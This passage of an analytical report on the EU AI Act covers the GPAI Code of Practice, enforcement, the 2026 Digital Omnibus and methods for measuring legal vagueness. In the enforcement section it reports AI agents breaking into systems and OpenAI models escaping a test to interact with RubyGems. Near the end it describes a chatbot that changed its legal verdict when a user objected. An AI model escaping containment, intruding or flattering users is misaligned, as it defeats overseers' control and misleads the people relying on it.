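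The Code turns the general definition into four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks themselves. The list is much more useful to an engineer than the general definition, because an engineer can test whether a model helps to build a weapon but could not test for effects on "society as a whole".

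The Code also has open terms. Under Commitment 8, a provider must allocate responsibility within the company for systemic risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (Measure 8.1). Measure 8.2 requires "appropriate" resources for the people who hold these responsibilities, and Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". A provider might reasonably ask how independent the person who gives assurance must be from the person who owns the risk.

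In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code was finished, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needed clarification. The report interprets the Code much as a court would interpret a statute, using its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, along with general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist.

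A provider that wants to know who should be responsible for systemic risk can now read the Act, the Code and a report on the Code, each with less legal force than the one before. The report, with its checklist, is probably the most useful of the three, but it appeared almost three months after the Commission could start imposing fines. It also does not clarify what "systemic risk" means, since Measure 8.1 concerns only who manages the risk.

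### Who decides what counts as a systemic risk?

Carey objects to this arrangement because it delegates key decisions to the companies that create the risks. The legislature left the definition open and referred the details to a code, which model developers helped to draft. The developers then carry out the evaluations and decide how to respond to the results. Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure and to neglect those that raise questions of principle. The third draft of the Code supports this concern, because it moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that providers had to consider to a list for "potential consideration".

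The final list fits the prediction only partly, because it includes harmful manipulation, which is very hard to measure, as the ban in Article 5 shows. The Code also cannot narrow the Act. When enforcement began, the Commission still named threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

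The reply to Carey is that regulators did not know enough to decide alone. Only the developers had trained such models, and they had most of the data on how the models behaved. Carey accepts that relying on their technical expertise seems reasonable, at least on the surface. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done voluntarily, using excerpts from the companies' own documents. Supporters can see the overlap as regulators learning from experience, and critics as companies' existing habits becoming the measure of compliance.

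The legislature's lack of knowledge is a better reason to let companies measure risk than to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a company finds that its model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 2% to 5%. The company is well placed to measure this, but it has no special expertise in whether the public should accept the increase. Under the Code, signatories nevertheless set their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, and because it has access to models and a scientific panel, it is better placed to do so than the legislature was in 2023.

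### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 specifies how providers must grant access to their models and how the Commission conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine. The text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

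The EU sent the first formal requests for information to dozens of companies in August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The threshold helps at this stage because it lets the AI Office decide whom to question without first proving that a model is dangerous.

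The numerical threshold is much less helpful in the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The dispute is about whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing, and the answer does not depend on how much compute was used to train it.

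*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The Commission, however, told the news site Tech Policy Press that the duties apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its large pre-training run. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who sees no clear consensus and traces the problem to the Act's origins in product law, which is built around placing goods on the market.

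The two positions are compatible if a provider must be able to show, when it releases a model, that it managed the risks during training. But that reading does not cover a model its developer never releases. A developer could train a model with a hundred times the threshold amount of compute, use it only internally and argue that it has no duties for that model under this chapter, even if the model breaks into another company's computers.

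The Commission seems to have taken a broader view of an earlier incident. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If the Act did require that report, at least some of its duties already cover incidents in testing.

Brando Benifei, who led the Act's negotiations for Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its provider fixes the problem. As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have fined a model provider or restricted a model under the Act.

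## The 2026 amendment: what was reworded and what was postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI is the legislature's answer to complaints that companies could not tell what the Act required of them. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, which is why accounts give different dates for its adoption. The regulation was signed on 8 July, the date it bears in the Official Journal. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

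In recital 2, the European Union legislature says that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", and that the people it consulted wanted more clarification. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives the same reasons and estimates savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing.

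### Three kinds of change

| Kind of change | Main examples |
|---|---|
| More precise wording | The definition of a safety component; the help a supplier owes a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one; two new bans |
| Duties removed or softened | AI literacy; registration of exempted systems; documentation for smaller companies; direct application of the high-risk requirements to machinery |
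| Later dates | High-risk requirements for Annex III uses, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027; for Annex I products, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The original provider's duties show how a list can make an open norm easier to use. Article 25 already required the provider to hand over "necessary information" and give "reasonably expected technical access". It now also mentions technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, so a firm that adapts a chatbot to rank job applicants can ask for specific things. The firm still has no right to any of these if the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

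Other changes made the Act less precise. The Commission can no longer prescribe a binding template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The legislature also added a rule that can limit the high-risk requirements where product law offers "an equivalent or higher level of protection". Manufacturers will not know which requirements this affects until the Commission specifies them in delegated acts, due by 2 August 2027.

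### The AI literacy duty in three versions

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI with an understanding of its risks. It has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including low-risk ones.

| Text | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff |
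| Commission proposal, 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to ensure a "sufficient level" |
| Digital Omnibus, 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing any specific level |

Suppose a travel agency with 40 employees uses a chatbot to draft replies to customers. The agency gives them an hour of training, and a quiz afterwards shows that 22 of the 40 know the chatbot can invent a flight time. Under the 2024 text, the agency could not tell whether this was sufficient, because the Act set no pass mark, syllabus or number of hours. An authority might reasonably have asked why the agency had not held a second session.

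The agency would have had no duty under the Commission's proposal. The final text gives it one, which it has probably met, since the quiz result no longer determines whether it complied. It is still unclear how much effort the duty requires. If the agency had only emailed everyone a link to a video, it could argue that this too was a measure to support literacy. Article 4 still requires companies to consider their employees' knowledge and the context in which they use AI, so a hospital that uses AI to read scans would presumably have to do more.

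The Commission had criticised the original duty as "unspecified", but proposed removing it instead of specifying it. It could have listed the topics that training must cover, for example, which casts doubt on its claim that there were no alternatives to compare. Parliament wanted to keep a binding duty. Its negotiating position of March 2026, passed by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, still required providers to help improve their employees' AI literacy, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council preferred a voluntary approach. COBALT describes the compromise as an "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort rather than achieve a result.

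Companies gained certainty here mainly because the law now requires less of them. The legislature justified this change by citing the burden on smaller firms. Deployers of high-risk systems still have separate training duties. The practical examples that the Commission must now publish may provide more detail.

The amendment softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4 but exposed some large companies to heavier penalties for breaching it. Article 99's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover do not cover Article 4, so penalties depend on national law. But the new Article 75c lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises up to the same amount for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model could therefore face such a fine for doing nothing about its employees' AI literacy.

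### Safety components

For "safety component", the legislature did the opposite and added text. The lift company's motor monitor no longer has a safety function if it is intended only to make maintenance cheaper. Article 6(1a) confirms that systems "solely used" for non-safety aspects of things such as convenience, performance or quality control are not safety components. But under Article 6(1b), a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

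Suppose a building owner trusts the monitor and cuts manual inspections from twelve a year to two. If the monitor then misses a worn part, someone could be hurt, although its provider never intended it as a safety device. One could argue that the monitor's failure endangered the passengers, or that the owner's decision to cut inspections did. The new text doesn't settle which view is right, although it does settle easy cases, such as a voice assistant in the lift.

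The Omnibus leaves the machinery law's different definition of a safety component unchanged, so the confusion that Schnitzer and colleagues observed is likely to continue.

### Machinery

The Omnibus also changed which law applies to AI in machines. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts, but apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only through those products' own laws. The legislature moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules.

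The Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the direct requirements for Section A products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the new requirements.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the view of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that workers have been left uncertain about their protection until August 2028, and that standards cannot make up for missing legal requirements because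 they can explain such requirements but not create them.

Workers have not lost any existing protection, because the high-risk requirements for machinery were originally due to apply only from August 2027. The Omnibus delayed them by a year, as it did for lifts and toys. General machinery safety law applies in the meantime. The forklift's brake also clearly fits the new definition of a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent injuries.

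Ståhl and Romani are more convincing about uncertainty, which they say affects manufacturers as well as workers. A lift manufacturer can already read the requirements it will have to meet, while a forklift manufacturer knows only that the delegated act must "reflect" them and offer a consistent level of protection. The Omnibus sets a date by which the new requirements must apply, but no deadline for the Commission to adopt them, so manufacturers could get the final text quite late.

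### What companies and civil society found unclear

Carmakers have faced similar uncertainty for longer, because vehicles have been in Section B from the start. In an interview for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* by Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), BMW asked when the AI requirements would be added to vehicle approval law, and whether the legislature would adapt them to cars or copy them unchanged.

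The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it. In September and October 2025, the researchers conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. They chose a varied group of participants, so the study shows what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

Most participants supported the Act's aims, but companies described several kinds of uncertainty:

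- They could not tell where the high-risk class begins. An industrial engineering company was still waiting for the examples that the EU had promised.
- They did not know who is responsible for a general-purpose model after another company has fine-tuned it. BMW pointed out that only the original developer can meet some duties, such as those on copyright.
- They did not know who would check their work. Tiplu, which makes medical software, had no designated body to ask.

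Uncertainty about the law had also affected contracts. Tiplu had seen tenders that required a product to meet "all legal requirements that may apply", now and in future. Such a clause makes the supplier bear the risk of every open term in the Act.

Some companies responded by avoiding high-risk AI, while others put off compliance until there were authorities to enforce it. This resembles the mix of too much and too little compliance that Calfee and Craswell's model predicts. But the interviews can't show how much of this was due to vague wording, since the missing authorities would also explain the delays.

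Civil society groups worried more about loopholes. One group could not tell how much an AI system must contribute to a court's decision before it counts as high-risk, and feared that providers would use this uncertainty to opt out. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, objected that some companies had helped cause the delays and then cited them as a reason to reopen the law.

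Many complaints were about duplication instead. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German banking rules it already follows. Clearer wording would not solve that problem, because a bank that understood both sets of rules would still have to do the paperwork twice.

The Omnibus took up some of the reforms that Hacker and colleagues called for:

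| Reform in the study | Result in the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Adjust the enforcement deadlines | Adopted |
| Give more support to smaller companies | Adopted in part, with some relief extended to small mid-caps |
| Rely more on sector-specific rules | Adopted for machinery; possible limits on duplicate requirements for other products |
| Align definitions across EU laws | "Safety component" reworded but not aligned with the machinery law |
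| Clarify duties for fine-tuned general-purpose models | Not adopted |
| Create a separate instrument on AI in employment | Not adopted |

The study appeared in the same month as the Commission's proposal, so the similarities probably reflect complaints that were already widespread. Hacker and colleagues define simplification as clarification rather than deregulation. By that definition, the change to safety components is a simplification, while the change to the literacy duty is mostly deregulation.

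### Did the amendment only buy time?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gave itself more time. The wording of the high-risk requirements largely supports this assessment. Providers must still reduce risk until it is "acceptable", use "sufficiently representative" data and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The legislature also left "significant risk of harm" in Article 6(3) unchanged.

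The amendment was not entirely cosmetic, however. It gave the machinery industry a different legal regime and the AI Office new powers to investigate and fine companies. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and more exact wording would not address this if the demands stayed the same.

In recital 40, the institutions argue that delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities had made the original dates unworkable. This argument is strong, because on 2 August 2026 companies had only draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the Official Journal had not yet listed any harmonised standard for the Act. By Kaplow's reasoning, postponing a duty until its content is ready can help as much as rewriting it.

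The postponement helps only if the missing content is published. By late October 2026, the Official Journal had listed one standard. In recital 40, the legislature says that the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time", but the high-risk requirements will start to apply even if those measures are not ready.

The sixteen-month postponement also has a lasting disadvantage for the people the Act protects, because the exemption for older systems now extends to products launched during those months. Under the original timetable, a recruitment tool launched in March 2027 would have had to meet the requirements from the first day. Under the new one, it can stay exempt for years if only private employers use it and its design doesn't change much.

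### Changing a deadline just before it falls

The Commission had originally proposed a flexible start date for the high-risk requirements. They would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, and to Annex I products twelve months after. The latest possible start dates were 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. For example, if the Commission had confirmed this on 1 February 2027, the Annex III requirements would have started on 1 August 2027.

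That would have made the start date depend on an open norm, since companies would have had to guess when the Commission would consider the measures "adequate". Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start dates at the two latest possible dates. Companies can now plan around them, but the requirements cannot start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

The Omnibus, which set the new dates, entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the Annex III requirements would have applied. According to COBALT, the negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but a disagreement over Annex I delayed them. In March, Finland had warned in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026) that adding new bans to the proposal would reduce predictability and push adoption closer to August. It wrote that companies needed notice well before then.

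Suppose a company needed six months to prepare for August 2026, so it had to decide in February whether to start. Starting then would cost an extra €100,000, because it would have to redo some of the work when the standards appeared. If it waited and the deadline stood, it would lose €1 million in fines and sales. Waiting therefore had the lower expected cost if the chance of the deadline standing was below 10%. Many companies could reasonably have judged the chance to be that low and waited. Because the deadline was postponed, a company that prepared for the date then in law spent €100,000 more than it would have by waiting.

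Relying on the proposal was also risky, because the final text differed from it. The Commission wanted to abolish registration for exempted systems, but the legislature kept it in a shorter form. The Commission also proposed giving existing content generators until 2 February 2027 to mark their output, but the legislature set the deadline at 2 December 2026, which gave providers that had planned around the proposal two months less to comply.

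A company would struggle to challenge the postponement under the principle of legal certainty, because the delay removed a burden and did not punish past conduct. But the principle covers rights as well as duties. Job applicants and benefit claimants had been told that the safeguards would start in August 2026, and learned less than two weeks beforehand that they would have to wait.

One late change may also make companies doubt the next deadline. With the same costs as before, the company in the example should still prepare for December 2027 if it thinks the date has at least a 10% chance of holding. A small firm that expects little enforcement might put the cost of missing the deadline at only €120,000. It would then prepare only if it thought that chance was at least 83%.

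## How vagueness in a law can be measured

The legislature reworded the definition of a safety component to make it clearer, but no published study appears to have tested whether readers now agree more often on what it covers. Researchers can measure vagueness in several ways. The simplest is to count vague words. Asking people to mark the terms they find open to interpretation takes more work, and asking them to apply a text to concrete cases and measuring how often they disagree takes the most. Most existing studies concern other laws or rules, but their methods would also work on the AI Act.

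### Counting vague words

A program can count the vague words in a law in seconds, using only a list of terms such as "appropriate" and "significant". It gives the same result every time, which makes it easy to compare two drafts, but the result depends on the list. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier list of 62 indeterminate legal terms whose compilers published neither the terms nor their method of choosing them.

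*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) measured hedging in the reports of eight online tools that tell companies which of the Act's duties apply to them. The study ran six typical systems through each tool and searched the 48 resulting reports for 213 hedge cues, words such as "may" that make a statement less definite. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained at least one, compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific prose.

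This figure describes the tools rather than the Act, and Tao and colleagues treat it only as a rough indicator. Some of the hedging was justified, because a tool often lacks the facts it needs. A good report would give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the answer, but it could contain as many hedge cues as an evasive report.

Counting hedge cues in the Act would also classify clear permissions as vague, because the Act uses "may" to grant permission, as Lawniczak (2025) points out in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*. The count would weight "appropriate" equally in "an appropriate level of accuracy", which can decide whether a product is lawful, and in a passing "where appropriate".

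Lawniczak sorts the Act's language by the kind of logic needed to represent it, as a step towards software that checks compliance. One category, "fuzziness", is for statements that can be true to a degree, with the examples "strictly necessary", "to the extent to which" and "at a minimum". Fuzzy logic gives each such statement a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). A police search for a missing child might score 0.9 for "strictly necessary", but someone has to choose that number, and people who disagree about the term will also disagree about the number. The paper's experiments did not yet include fuzzy expressions.

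The last example also shows the risk of judging a phrase by its appearance. Article 11 uses "at a minimum" to introduce the documents a provider must always supply, so the phrase sets a fairly clear lower limit.

### Asking readers to mark open terms

Guitton and colleagues had people find the open terms. In the main part of their 26-person study, 20 law students worked in pairs, and each pair read about 5,000 words from four texts: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a related directive on law enforcement, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The students had to mark a word as "open-textured" if it could stand for more than one quantity, had a broad range of meanings, lacked an agreed definition or expressed a value. This definition is much broader than Hart's idea of open texture and includes both vagueness and ambiguity.

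The students also rated the vagueness of each marked word from 1 (low) to 5 (high), or as "uncertain". The instructions gave "month" as an example of a word that might be rated low, since a month can have 28 to 31 days, and "freedom" as an example of a high one.

Guitton and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

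A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most words in a law are not open. If two readers each mark 100 words at random in a text of 1,000, they will agree on about 82% of the text, mostly by leaving the same words unmarked. If 73 of their 100 marked words are the same, they agree on 94.6% of the text and kappa is (0.946 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.70. If only 32 are the same, they still agree on 86.4%, but kappa falls to 0.24.

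The students' average kappa was also 0.24 when they worked alone. Each student then looked at the words that only their partner had marked and decided which to add to their own list. After this round, the average rose to 0.70.

The higher figure shows that law students accept many of a colleague's suggestions, but not that they notice the same words. Their task was to add words, not remove them, so agreement could hardly have fallen. To check for careless answers, Guitton and colleagues compared the reasons students gave in the two rounds. The reasons were similar, which makes random answers less likely, but students may still have deferred to their partners.

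The ratings were less consistent than the markings. When both partners had marked a word, their ratings differed by an average of 1.1 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. Guitton and colleagues consider this a high level of agreement. But two people picking from the five values at random would differ by 1.6 points on average, so the scale is a fairly rough measure.

The share of a law that counts as open also depends on how many readers must agree. In the GDPR, 48% of clauses contained an open term when both students in a pair had to mark it independently, and 75% did when one student was enough. A company's lawyers need only one plausible reading to start a dispute, which is an argument for the higher figure. But the students' longer lists also included words such as "years" and "everyone", which rarely cause trouble.

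The students marked words without considering how courts had interpreted them, so a term that judges had settled years ago could count as just as vague as one that no court had examined. In Article 5 of the AI Act, for example, "materially distorting" and "significant harm" might receive the same rating, although only the first has a long history in consumer law.

The method at least takes little work, since a simpler list compiled by four people flagged 60% of all clauses in the four texts, compared with 66% for the 20 students, and the two lists mostly flagged the same clauses. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the task to language models.

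The same person can also read a provision differently the second time. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), a study from Maastricht University, had annotators label parts of EU provisions, such as definitions, exceptions, quantities and duties. Some labelled the same text twice, not always with the same labels. Agreement between annotators rose when they revised their work, which suggests that some differences were slips. But the annotators had understood the guidelines and taken the task seriously, so the study concludes that some provisions have several valid readings.

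A single round of labelling sentences cannot separate slips from real differences of interpretation. Even perfect agreement on the labels would not show that people interpret the law the same way, because two people can agree that a sentence is an exception and still disagree about whom it exempts.

### Measuring disagreement about cases

A company mainly wants to know whether the law permits its product. Researchers can study this directly by giving several readers the same text and cases, then comparing their answers.

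The closest example for the AI Act is *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including tools for hiring and credit scoring. Three members of a six-person team with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a particular article. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two raters. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

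Ratings varied most for Article 10, which requires "sufficiently representative" data, and Article 15, which requires "appropriate" accuracy. The widest split on a single excerpt was over "acceptable" risk in Article 9, where a credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s. Vague wording would be expected to produce this pattern, but the raters also contributed to it, as one was much stricter than the rest and another much more lenient. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.79.

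He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure disagreement as entropy, which describes how evenly answers are spread. If a share P(y) of the interpreters gives the answer y, the entropy is

H = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

The measure is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers are evenly split. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, used five language models as interpreters. Instead of laws, it used 56 rules adapted from the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its models. The five models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's answer differed from the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely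 for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to rewrite the rules, as an authority does when it turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. The other was to keep a rule's wording and instruct all the models to interpret it the same way, for example narrowly. Both made the judgments more consistent, although the instructions helped with some rules much more than with others.

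The European Commission gives similar instructions when it calls for a narrow reading of the bans in Article 5 and of the exception in Article 6(3). Such instructions can make readers agree with each other more, whether or not the legislature intended the narrow reading.

To rewrite a rule, He and colleagues propose minimising disagreement in the worst case while penalising undesirable changes such as extra length. Without the penalty, a program could keep reducing disagreement by adding detail until the rule was too long to use. Braithwaite saw the same problem in American nursing home regulation.

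### The DELTA score

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a simpler measure called DELTA. They use "ambiguity" for any disagreement about what a text permits, so their term includes vagueness. The score takes five steps:

1. Choose a set of cases and a group of readers.
2. Ask every reader whether the text permits each case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A reader who answers "permitted" and "not prohibited" counts as 1, the opposite counts as 0, and a mixed answer counts as 0.5.
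3. For each case, average these values across the readers to get p.
4. Calculate 4p(1 − p) for each case.
5. Average the results across all cases.

The formula is based on the chance that two randomly chosen verdicts on a case conflict, which is 2p(1 − p). This chance is at most one half, so Dong and colleagues double it to get a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose ten readers decide whether a provider may sell a recruitment tool under two versions of a rule on test data. The open version requires "sufficiently representative" data, while the concrete version requires at least 200 job applications from each group.

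| Test data | p, open wording | Score | p, concrete wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 applications per group, all from one city | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 400 per group, nationwide but eight years old | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 per group, recent and nationwide, but with some people counted twice | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Average (DELTA score) | | 0.73 | | 0.24 |

By this measure, the concrete wording causes about a third as much disagreement. Some disagreement remains because one reader in ten may still wonder whether a person who applied twice counts once or twice.

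A p of 0.5 can mean that five readers are sure the tool is lawful and five are sure it is not, or that all ten are undecided. The score is 1 either way, but Dong and colleagues show how to separate the two:

4p(1 − p) = (4/n) Σ x(1 − x) + 4s²

Here n is the number of readers, x is each reader's value from step 2, and s² is the variance of those values. The first term measures indecision and the second measures differences between readers. Separating the two helps in choosing a remedy, because a single ruling can end a dispute between two confident groups, whereas undecided readers may need worked examples.

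For yes-or-no answers, entropy and 4p(1 − p) rank individual cases in the same order, so the choice of formula matters less than the choice of cases and readers.

### Comparing simulated readers with people

Recruiting hundreds of readers is expensive, so Dong and colleagues tested whether language models could replace them. They wrote 20 possible university policies on speech, ranging from a ban on physical violence to a statement that the university "values courage". American adults judged how the policies applied to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty people, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, rated each policy. A language model judged the same cases while playing 30 people with a stake in the issue.

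The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48, where 1 means that both rank the policies in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The simulated scores therefore partly match the human ones, but not closely enough for simulated readers to replace people in a study of an actual law.

Simpler methods did worse. Ratings from a dictionary that scores about 40,000 English words from abstract to concrete had almost no relationship with human disagreement, which is a good reason to distrust word counts. When a language model was asked directly how ambiguous each policy was, its answers had a somewhat stronger but still weak relationship with disagreement.

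Direct ratings can mislead because a text can sound precise and still be disputed. To demonstrate this, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 more policies, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but depended on facts that both sides would classify the same way, and the other ten sounded concrete but depended on a contested idea. DELTA correctly gave the first ten the lowest scores, while the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they designed this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings.

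Language models can be unreliable in other ways. In the study by Marino and colleagues, the best model came within one point of the median human rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts, but matching the median doesn't show how widely the experts disagree. Tao and colleagues also describe a chatbot that told a user a system was prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

Even with human readers, a DELTA score means little by itself, because harder cases raise the score of any text. A score of 0.4 for Article 6 in one study and 0.6 for Article 10 in another would not mean that Article 10 is vaguer. The share of systems that appliedAI could not classify similarly depended on the mix of systems it examined.

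Dong and colleagues have not yet tested whether the score predicts real disputes. They cite a study by Hall and Paschal that tested a different measure this way on prediction markets, where people bet on events under written contracts. Given one contract that led to a dispute and one that did not, Hall and Paschal's clarity ratings would identify the disputed one about three times in four. But someone has to design the rating criteria separately for each subject.

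### Do vaguer texts win wider support?

Dong and colleagues studied four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, in which participants had split into two camps. Vaguer statements were no more likely to win support from both camps. This does not support the argument that open wording helps opponents agree on a text.

They also used data from a British experiment in which an AI system wrote compromise statements for small groups. Vaguer statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness thus seems to have reduced supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

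The results are only indirect evidence about the AI Act. The participants were members of the public rating short statements, and they lost nothing by rejecting one. Parliament and the Council had to agree on a single text or have no law, so they may still have needed the word "appropriate" to reach a deal. The DELTA scores in this part of the study also came entirely from simulated readers.

### Finding cases that divide readers

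*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) presents a systematic way to produce cases that reveal disagreement about what a law means. Nine language models each turned ten EU provisions into trees of conditions linked by words such as "and" and "or". A program compared the trees for each provision in pairs and searched for combinations of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Another language model then turned some of these combinations into short stories for a lawyer to assess.

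One of the ten provisions was Article 5 of the AI Act. Eight of the models split evenly on whether it bans a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. The Act prohibits this kind of categorisation but exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data sets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Four models treated the last phrase as a separate exception for the police. The other four applied it only to lawfully acquired data. Vernie and Grabmair note that the Commission and civil society groups disagree about the same clause.

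This is an ambiguity, because each reading is clear, and the legislature could resolve it by restructuring the sentence. The method is less suited to vague terms. If a tree contains the condition "the harm is significant", the program can only treat it as true or false, so it would not detect that readers disagree about which harms are significant.

The trees can also differ because a model made a mistake. For the EU directive on unfair contract terms, one model required both of two conditions when either was enough. A lawyer therefore has to check whether a case reveals a problem in the law or only an error by the model.

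### Testing one article before and after guidelines

Vernie and Grabmair suggest using their method to compare a law before and after an amendment. Researchers could test the Commission's guidelines in a similar way, but no published study appears to have measured whether the guidelines make readers agree more about an article of the AI Act.

The study by Schnitzer and colleagues predates the guidelines, but its participants classified their own systems, so it has no common set of cases to retest. The ratings by Marino and colleagues are a better starting point, because the excerpts and ratings are public and reflect the state of the law in September 2025. Once harmonised standards on data and accuracy are available, new raters could consult them while assessing the same excerpts.

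A study of the exception in Article 6(3) could work as follows:

1. Researchers write 40 descriptions of recruitment tools, mostly borderline, with enough detail for a decision. None repeats an example from the guidelines, since readers could then simply look up the answer.
2. They recruit 120 lawyers, developers and officials from several member states and divide them into two groups at random. One group receives the article and its recitals, and the other also receives the guidelines.
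3. Every reader decides whether each tool is high-risk and whether any doubt is due to missing facts, unclear wording or difficulty in finding the right rule.
4. A few weeks later, the readers judge some of the cases again, which shows how often they contradict themselves.
5. The researchers calculate DELTA scores for each case in both groups.

The study would need fewer people if the same readers saw the article first and the guidelines later, but they might remember their first answers. The groups also need to be fairly large. If 70% of all lawyers, developers and officials would call a tool high-risk, a random sample of 30 could easily show 54% or 86%, and the score for that case could range from 0.48 to 0.99. With 60 readers, the likely range narrows to 58% to 82%. Averaging over 40 cases makes the overall result more reliable.

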